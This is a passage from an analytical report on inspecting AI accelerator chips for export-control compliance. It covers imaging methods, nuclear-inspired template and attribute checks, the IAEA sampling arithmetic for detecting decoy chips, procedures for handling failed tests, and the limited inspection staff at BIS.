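Block-level infrared images are still useful for detecting a substitute. Huang says in his 2024 update that they can show whether a chip has the right amount of built-in memory and the right number of cores. He thinks this would deter most counterfeits and substitutions. An A100's circuits should look clearly different from an H100's, but an H100 and an H20 would probably look alike, because infrared shows switched-off blocks just as it shows working ones.

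By 2024 Huang had built a machine that could automatically focus and scan a whole chip in minutes, taking seconds per square millimetre. At five seconds per square millimetre, an H100's die would take about 68 minutes to scan. In *Archive for the ‘IRIS’ Category* (2024), Huang explains how software joins the images together and gives the width of a single image as 0.8 millimetres. Covering the H100's die would take almost 1,300 images if they were square and did not overlap.

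None of the chips in these publications is an accelerator. They include a touchscreen controller 3.9 millimetres wide, an older processor 8 millimetres wide and small test chips. Huang intends the method mainly for security chips, which don't need the smallest transistors. An H100 would be harder to image because of its size and density. Rough silicon also blurs the image. A trial on a few H100s, A100s and H20s would quickly show whether an inspector could tell them apart.

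#### Finer images

X-ray ptychography can show the transistors without destroying the chip. It combines many overlapping X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional image, and in 2017 a team at the Swiss Light Source reached a resolution of about 15 nanometres. The tightest wiring in a chip like the H100 repeats every few tens of nanometres, so this resolution is fine enough to follow much of it.

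The X-ray source fills a building, and few like it exist. Scanning is also slow. Huang's update gives a rate of about three hours for "20 cubic microns". Even if that means a cube 20 micrometres on each side, scanning the whole area of an H100's die would take about 700 years. An inspector could use the method to examine a few suspicious spots, but would have to take the chip to the laboratory and guard it on the way.

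| Method | Finest detail | Use on an H100 | State of the chip afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-ray | About 1 micrometre, mainly in metal | Package layout, solder, memory stacks | Intact |
| Infrared (IRIS) | 1 to 2 micrometres | Large circuit blocks | Intact, if its back is bare |
| X-ray ptychography | About 15 nanometres | Tiny areas only | Intact, but it has to travel |
| Electron microscope | A few nanometres | Individual transistors, layer by layer | Destroyed |

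All four methods show a chip's structure but not whether it works. A broken H100 gives the same image as a working one, and a chip has to be off while someone photographs its back. The inspector should therefore run the challenges on that chip just before removing its heat sink.

The two kinds of evidence also work together against a chip with extra circuits that recognise a test and supply the expected answers. Huang proposes making the test so complex that such circuits would have to be large enough to see in infrared. He acknowledges that some changes would escape every imaging method in the table, such as altering the chemical treatment of the silicon without moving any wires. Such changes matter to someone who fears a backdoor in a security chip, but they would not help an operator hide a missing H100, because the altered chip would still be an H100.

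### Cutting a few chips open

An electron microscope images only the surface, so a laboratory has to remove the chip's layers one at a time and scan each. Companies already do related work on accelerators. TechInsights' *NVIDIA H100 Hopper TSMC CoWoS-S Flip Chip Ball Grid Array* advertises a structural and materials analysis of the H100's package, and the company's *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes running realistic workloads on a newer server before analysing the structure of its memory.

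Baker and colleagues suggest this destructive inspection when the inspector trusts neither the chip's designer nor its factory. A designer could understate a chip's speed so that it escapes a limit. The inspector could check the claim approximately by comparing the chip with known devices. To check it precisely, they could strip and scan a random sample of chips, work out how many operations the circuits can do per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately, for example from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

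Securing hardware to this standard may be slow, technically difficult and expensive. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors can save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scanning them all at once, but at $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100, a hundred copies would cost $2.5 million to $3 million before any laboratory fees. An inventory inspector would rarely need this method, since reference measurements for a known commercial model already exist or are easy to make. The method is better suited to an unfamiliar chip from a rival state.

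### Templates and attributes

Arms-control researchers have long worked on how to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead without revealing the warhead's design. They have two main approaches.

In an attribute check, the inspector measures a few agreed properties, such as the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and a certain mix of isotopes. This reveals little about the weapon's design, but any object with those properties passes, including a lump of suitable plutonium that was never part of a weapon.

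In a template check, the inspector records the radiation pattern of one warhead believed to be genuine and compares the others with it. A fake then has to match in far more detail. But the pattern is secret, and if the first warhead was a fake, every similar fake will match.

Engineers have tried to protect the host's secrets with an information barrier, a box that makes the full measurement but displays only a pass or a fail. Both sides then have to trust the box, since it could leak the host's data or show the inspector a pass whatever it measures.

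In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this. The host secretly loads each detector with the negative of the expected image, so that a genuine warhead produces a uniform, blank result. The inspector chooses at random which detector to use on the trusted warhead and which to use on the one being tested. A host who loaded a detector with a negative that matched a fake would therefore risk being caught when the inspector used that detector on the trusted warhead.

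Most of this secrecy problem disappears for a commercial accelerator. An inspector can buy an H100, measure every aspect of it and publish the results. The main secrets at a data centre are the AI models and customer data on the machines, and the operator can remove these before the test.

Finding a genuine chip to use as a reference is also easier. The inspector can buy chips from several sellers or pick them at random at the factory, and fakes from independent sources would be unlikely to match one another.

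The 12-second limit and the 80 GB memory minimum are attributes, and a B200 meets both. Rounding patterns, package dimensions and infrared images are closer to templates, and would show at once that the B200 is not an H100. Attributes are enough for an inspector who only wants to know that a site has enough computing power, but an inspector who wants to know whether a particular chip model has left the country also needs a template.

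A template for a chip must allow for variation among genuine chips. Nvidia, for example, uses more than one memory supplier. TechInsights found SK hynix memory in the B200's generation of chips and Micron memory in the later B300 server. If the supplier changed within one model, a genuine chip might not match a reference from an earlier batch, so the inspector should collect references from several production dates.

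The comparison with warheads becomes closer if a state designs its own accelerators and keeps the design secret. The state might refuse to hand over a reference chip or let anyone photograph the die. Speed and memory tests would then be the natural compromise, because they measure what the chip can do but reveal little about its design. The state could still make a fast chip look slow during the test. Baker and colleagues want to catch this kind of false specification by stripping a sample.

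### Inspections under an international agreement

Scher and Thiergart propose inspections as the low-tech way to locate AI chips. Countries would declare the data centres that house the chips, count and identify them, and keep a register up to date. Inspectors would then visit to confirm that a random sample of the expected chips was present. If chips could move between visits, the agreement would add cameras and perimeter controls. Everything entering or leaving would pass through jointly monitored gates, a measure for which they cite the US–Soviet START treaty on nuclear arms.

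Another proposal is to move chips into fewer data centres, so that there are fewer sites to watch. The owners would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Another register might cover data centres that have no AI chips but could house them later, perhaps those that draw more than a megawatt, which is enough to power around 1,000 H100s.

They think this approach is technically feasible today, while secure location checks built into chips are at least two years away. The main obstacle is political, since states would have to admit foreign inspectors or accept continuous monitoring. In addition, millions of relevant chips were already in use with no central record. Most of their feasibility ratings are quick, low-confidence estimates, and all assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

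Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections, perhaps with cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. Small users might be exempt. They borrow several practices from nuclear inspections:

- the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times;
- cameras show signs of any tampering, and inspectors check them on site;
- inspectors visit during construction, to make sure that the building has no hidden rooms.

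The working paper treats cameras and searches for secret data centres only as supplements, because each is either too limited or too easy to evade. Interviews and whistleblower protection would help cover the gaps, since diverting many chips takes many people. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and by its own account many of the technologies in it have yet to be built or tested under attack.

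Both proposals are better at locating and tracking chips than at testing them. Scher and Thiergart's list for data-centre visits covers the number and identity of the chips, signs of tampering, site security and total power. It includes no test of speed or memory, so a weaker chip with a copied key could pass if it showed no sign of tampering. Adding the metered challenges would take about 15 minutes per group of servers, much less time than getting an inspector into the building.

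## How many chips to test and what to do when one fails

Removing a heat sink and examining the package takes about an hour per chip, so an inspector at a site with 10,000 chips can examine only a sample this way. The right sample size depends on how many decoys the inspector is prepared to miss. The sample is of little use if the operator knows beforehand which chips are in it.

### The arithmetic of a random sample

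Suppose 100 of the 10,000 recorded chips are decoys, and the inspector picks 300 at random without picking any chip twice. The first pick is genuine with a probability of 9,900/10,000. If it is, 9,899 genuine chips remain among the other 9,999, and so on. The probability that all 300 are genuine is

9,900/10,000 × 9,899/9,999 × … × 9,601/9,701 ≈ 0.047

so the inspector finds at least one decoy about 95% of the time. With only 10 decoys, the same sample finds one about 26% of the time, and the inspector needs about 2,600 tests to get back to 95%.

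The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a shortcut for this sum. In its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022) gives the sample size as

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

rounded up, where *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number of falsified ones and *β* is the accepted chance of missing them all. With *β* at 0.05, it gives 296 tests for 100 decoys and 2,589 for 10.

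The number of tests needed depends much more on the share of decoys than on the size of the site. If 1% of the chips are decoys, the inspector needs 259 tests at a site with 1,000 chips and 300 at a site with 100,000. If only ten chips at a 10,000-chip site are decoys, the inspector has to test about a quarter of the chips to detect that any are present.

Somebody therefore has to decide how many missing chips matter. The IAEA starts from a "goal amount", the quantity of material whose loss it wants to detect. A US rule of November 2026 on renting out chips remotely has a threshold that could serve the same purpose. According to MeriTalk, the threshold is 12 million in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Detecting a loss of that size among 10,000 chips takes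 only 40 tests.

#### Imperfect tests

These figures are for a test that catches every decoy it is used on. If it catches only 90% of them, the chance of finding at least one of 100 decoys with 300 tests falls only slightly, from about 95% to 93.5%.

False alarms cause more trouble. If the test wrongly fails one genuine chip in 1,000, a sample of 300 produces at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. With 100 decoys at the site, the inspector can expect an average of 2.7 failures from decoys and 0.3 from genuine chips, so about nine in ten chips that fail are decoys. With 10 decoys, the averages are 0.27 from decoys and 0.3 from genuine chips, so a chip that fails is slightly more likely to be genuine than a decoy.

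### A cheap test for every chip

Examining 2,600 packages at an hour each would take 2,600 hours. Suppose the inspector instead runs a timed challenge on all 10,000 chips, and the challenge catches only half the decoys and wrongly fails one genuine chip in 1,000. With 10 decoys at the site, about 5 decoys and 10 genuine chips fail. Examining those 15 packages takes 15 hours, and there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is a decoy.

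That last figure is too optimistic, because it is calculated as if each decoy passed or failed the challenge independently. An operator who has found one kind of decoy that passes will probably use it for all ten, and then the challenge catches none. The inspector should therefore also examine a random sample of the chips that passed. Examining 300 of them brings the total to 315 hours and gives a 95% chance of finding a decoy if 100 got through the challenge, but only 26% if 10 did.

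### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA sorts falsified items by how much of the declared material is missing. In a gross defect, all or most of it is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. For chips, an empty shell is a gross defect, and an A100 in place of an H100 is a partial defect.

The category affects how many chips the inspector has to test, as well as which instrument to use. An operator who wants to free the computing power of 100 H100s needs 100 empty shells, but has to falsify many more entries if each stand-in still does part of the work. The more entries are false, the fewer the inspector has to test to find one. The table applies the IAEA's formula to a site with 10,000 H100s, using the matrix speeds given earlier.

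| Stand-in for an H100 | Defect | Speed lost per entry | False entries needed | Tests for a 95% chance | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty shell | Gross | 100% | 100 | 296 | Any computation |
| H20 | Partial, nearly gross | 85% | 118 | 251 | Matrix challenge with a loose limit |
| A100 | Partial | 68% | 147 | 202 | Matrix challenge |
| H100 PCIe card | Partial | 24% | 425 | 71 | Memory speed |
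| Chip 5% slower | Bias | 5% | 2,000 | 15 | Careful comparison with reference chips |

The IAEA's "nested" sampling plans divide the sample among two or three measurement methods so that few items need the most precise one. A chip inspector could similarly run a quick challenge on hundreds of chips and a careful comparison on about 15.

Chips differ from uranium in two ways that change this plan. First, an operator can remove 5% of the powder from a drum, but can't remove and sell 5% of an H100. A small shortfall in a chip's test result is therefore more likely to be ordinary variation between genuine chips, so the inspector can spend little effort on bias defects. Second, an export inspector cares where each H100 is, regardless of what has replaced it. For that inspector, 100 missing H100s mean 100 false entries in every row of the table, so all 296 tests have to be precise enough to catch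 the most convincing stand-in.

### Eight chips to a server

The calculations so far treat each chip as a separate item, but 10,000 accelerators usually sit in 1,250 servers of eight. An inspector who tests all eight chips in each of 38 servers runs 304 tests and visits few racks. But if the operator has replaced whole servers with dummies, the inspector will probably miss them, because 104 decoys then occupy only 13 servers.

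| Where the decoys are | All eight chips in 38 servers | One chip in each of 300 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 dummy servers (104 decoys) | 33% | 97% |
| One decoy in each of 100 servers | 96% | 95% |

Testing whole servers would require a sample of 258 servers for a 95% chance of detecting the dummies. The IAEA has a similar problem with fuel assemblies stored in baskets, and uses two-stage plans that set one sample size for the baskets and another for the assemblies inside.

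The best plan is probably to spread the chip tests over many servers and to test more chips per server when the test takes less effort. In each selected server, the inspector can give all eight accelerators a timed challenge at once, which takes no longer than testing one and stops a single working chip from answering for its neighbours. The inspector then examines the package of only one chip, picked at random. If the register lists chips by position, picking every eighth chip instead would lead the inspector to the same slot in every server, and the operator could put decoys in the other seven.

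### Choosing the sample at the last moment

An operator who knows in advance which 300 chips will be tested can pass with only those 300 genuine chips and divert the other 9,700. The inspector should therefore draw the sample only after the operator has declared which chip is in which slot and all movement of hardware has stopped.

If the tests take several days, the inspector should also draw a new batch each day. If the inspector hands over the full list on Monday, the operator has until Thursday to prepare the last chips on it.

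An operator might suspect that the inspector is rigging the random draw to look at particular customers' machines. To rule this out, the inspector can choose a secret number and give the operator its hash. The operator can then name a second number, and a public rule uses both numbers to pick the sample, so neither side can control which chips are picked.

### Borrowed chips and advance notice

Drawing the sample late does not help if the operator has filled every slot with genuine chips for the visit. How many chips an operator can borrow depends largely on how much notice it gets. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, a state gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. Replacing 13 dummy servers takes one lorry, so 24 hours may be plenty of time to make the swap.

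The IAEA calls it "borrowing" when facilities move material between them so that inspectors count it twice. One countermeasure is for the inspector to put a tamper-evident seal across each tested server's lid and its rack, and leave it there until the team has finished at the last site. The servers can keep running, and checking a seal is quick because the inspector only has to see whether it is broken. But repairs have to wait or be done on camera. Seals also don't help against chips the operator borrowed before the inspector arrived, unless they stay on until the lender wants the chips back.

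Inspecting several sites at the same time prevents operators from moving chips between them and requires no seals, but each site needs its own team. It also covers only the sites on the list, so an operator who rents chips from someone outside the register can still pass.

Unannounced repeat visits work against borrowed chips from any source, because the operator would have to keep the chips permanently. The visits needn't be frequent. Suppose the inspector returns without notice a few weeks after one in five announced visits and tests 300 chips. An operator who has returned 100 borrowed chips has about a 19% chance of being caught after each announced visit, and an 88% chance over ten. The IAEA may carry out some of its routine inspections without notice, and lets short-notice random inspections replace simultaneous ones at fuel fabrication plants. These short-notice inspections depend on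 operators filing their operating data in near real time, so the inspector arrives with a declaration the operator made before knowing of the visit. A chip register that operators updated daily could serve the same purpose.

Unannounced visits are legally difficult because a US officer abroad needs the host country's cooperation, and requesting it from the foreign ministry gives advance notice of the visit. Where the law allows only announced visits, the best substitute is probably a combination of seals that stay on for weeks and remote checks at random times.

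### What to do when a chip fails

Most chips that fail at an honest site are genuine, so the inspector needs a fixed procedure that clears them quickly without giving a dishonest operator time to swap one. The inspector keeps the chip in sight or under seal throughout, because an operator left alone with it overnight, for example to let it cool, can replace it.

1. **Repeat.** The inspector runs the test twice more with fresh nonces, and clears the chip only if it passes both times.
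2. **Change the host.** The inspector connects the accelerator to their own host computer, with software they know. If the chip now passes, the fault was in the server.
3. **Cool the chip.** The operator restores the standard power limit and leaves the chip idle. The inspector tests it from cold and again under sustained load.
4. **Compare it with a reference chip.** The inspector puts a known genuine chip of the same model in the same position, or in a similar server nearby. If that chip is slow too, the cause is in the room or the rack.
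5. **Examine it.** The technician removes the heat sink and the inspector checks the package.
6. **Report.** The inspector records every result, including the ones the chip passed.

If errors in successive runs are independent, the first step's rule of clearing a chip only after two passes cuts false alarms from one in 1,000 to about two in a million, while the share of decoys caught drops only from 90% to 89%. If one pass were enough, that share would drop to 73%. Errors are not fully independent, because a slow chip tends to stay slow, so the later steps change the chip's surroundings.

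Innocent causes leave different traces.

| Cause | How it shows | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The signed identity is right, but the chip is slow or short of memory in every run | Error logs, a repair record and the package |
| Throttling | The chip passes from cold and slows down under load, or has a low power limit | Cooling and the standard power limit |
| Updated software | Many chips start failing on the same day, or their firmware measurements no longer match the reference values | New reference values from the maker and a test on the inspector's host |
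| Warranty replacement | The chip performs perfectly, but its key is not on the register | The maker's record of both chips |

Warranty replacements need the most care, because an operator could report a healthy H100 as broken, sell it and show the inspector an invoice for its replacement. The maker should therefore confirm that it received the old chip, and the inspector should ask the maker to revoke that chip's certificate.

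If the cause is a fault, the inspector should also correct the chip's capability on the register.

#### What to report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has three ratings that suit these outcomes. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), a check is "favorable" if the buyer complies with the rules, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation such as diversion, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete it. BIS guidance calls for an investigative lead after an unfavorable result, and for putting the buyer on a watch list after an unfavorable or unverified one. A confirmed decoy would be rated unfavorable, but a chip that keeps failing is better recorded as unverified if the inspector can prove neither a fault nor fraud.

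Inspectors should also record refusals. An operator who won't let the inspector change the host or remove a heat sink may be protecting a customer's data or an expensive machine. But if refusing had no consequences, every operator with a decoy would refuse. Baker and colleagues note that an inspector could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

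If one chip in a sample of 300 is confirmed as a decoy, the estimate for a site with 10,000 chips is about 33 decoys, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to about 180. When the IAEA confirms a defect, it takes a follow-up sample. A chip inspector would first test the other chips in the same server and delivery, because decoys probably come in batches. The inspector would then draw a new random sample from the whole site.

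### How many inspectors there are

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes no count of its checks on AI chips. Its *Annual Report to Congress* gives 1,840 end-use checks for all goods in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Export control officers, who are posted at US embassies and consulates, did about 88% of the checks.

There are very few of these officers. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that 11 were doing checks overseas, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. The Atlantic later reported about a dozen agents abroad, out of fewer than 200 in all, as relayed by the conservative site RedState in *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). If 11 officers did 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, they averaged about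 147 each, or three a week.

That leaves less than two working days per check, including travel and paperwork. An officer could run a remote or simultaneous challenge on hundreds of servers in that time, but opening 300 servers at half an hour each would take almost four weeks.

The number of chips has grown much faster than any staff could. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that the US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If 1% of those were decoys, testing about 300 chips at random would probably find at least one. But those 300 chips could be at dozens of sites, and testers would need access to each site.

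BIS analysts use shipping records, licences and intelligence to pick high-risk shipments and buyers, rather than sampling at random. This probably finds more violations per visit, but BIS can't tell from a run of clean results how many decoys there are elsewhere.

The inspector general counted 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, against nearly 1.8 million exports there, or about one check per 10,000 exports. Of the 642 checks BIS selected there over five years, 99 were still open in its records. Officers had never carried out 23 of those, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog only through the audit, and they accepted its recommendations. The backlog suggests that more visits would not be enough if nobody acts on the results.

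Former officials make a similar complaint about chips. One told CBS News that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that their directors did nothing (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). Former officials also say that up to 50 skilled staff left over 18 months. These sources are anonymous, and the Commerce Department did not respond to CBS.

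The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, shows how slowly a check can lead to action. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and visited it with Singaporean authorities in June 2025, MeriTalk reports. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, but according to RedState the US government added it to its list of restricted buyers only in November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

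David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told the February hearing that the agency's resources were "spread thin", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. The administration's budget request for 2027 would add 370 positions and raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has demanded the results of all end-use checks on AI chips and servers in Asia, including cancelled ones. If the committee publishes them, they could provide the first official count for chips alone.
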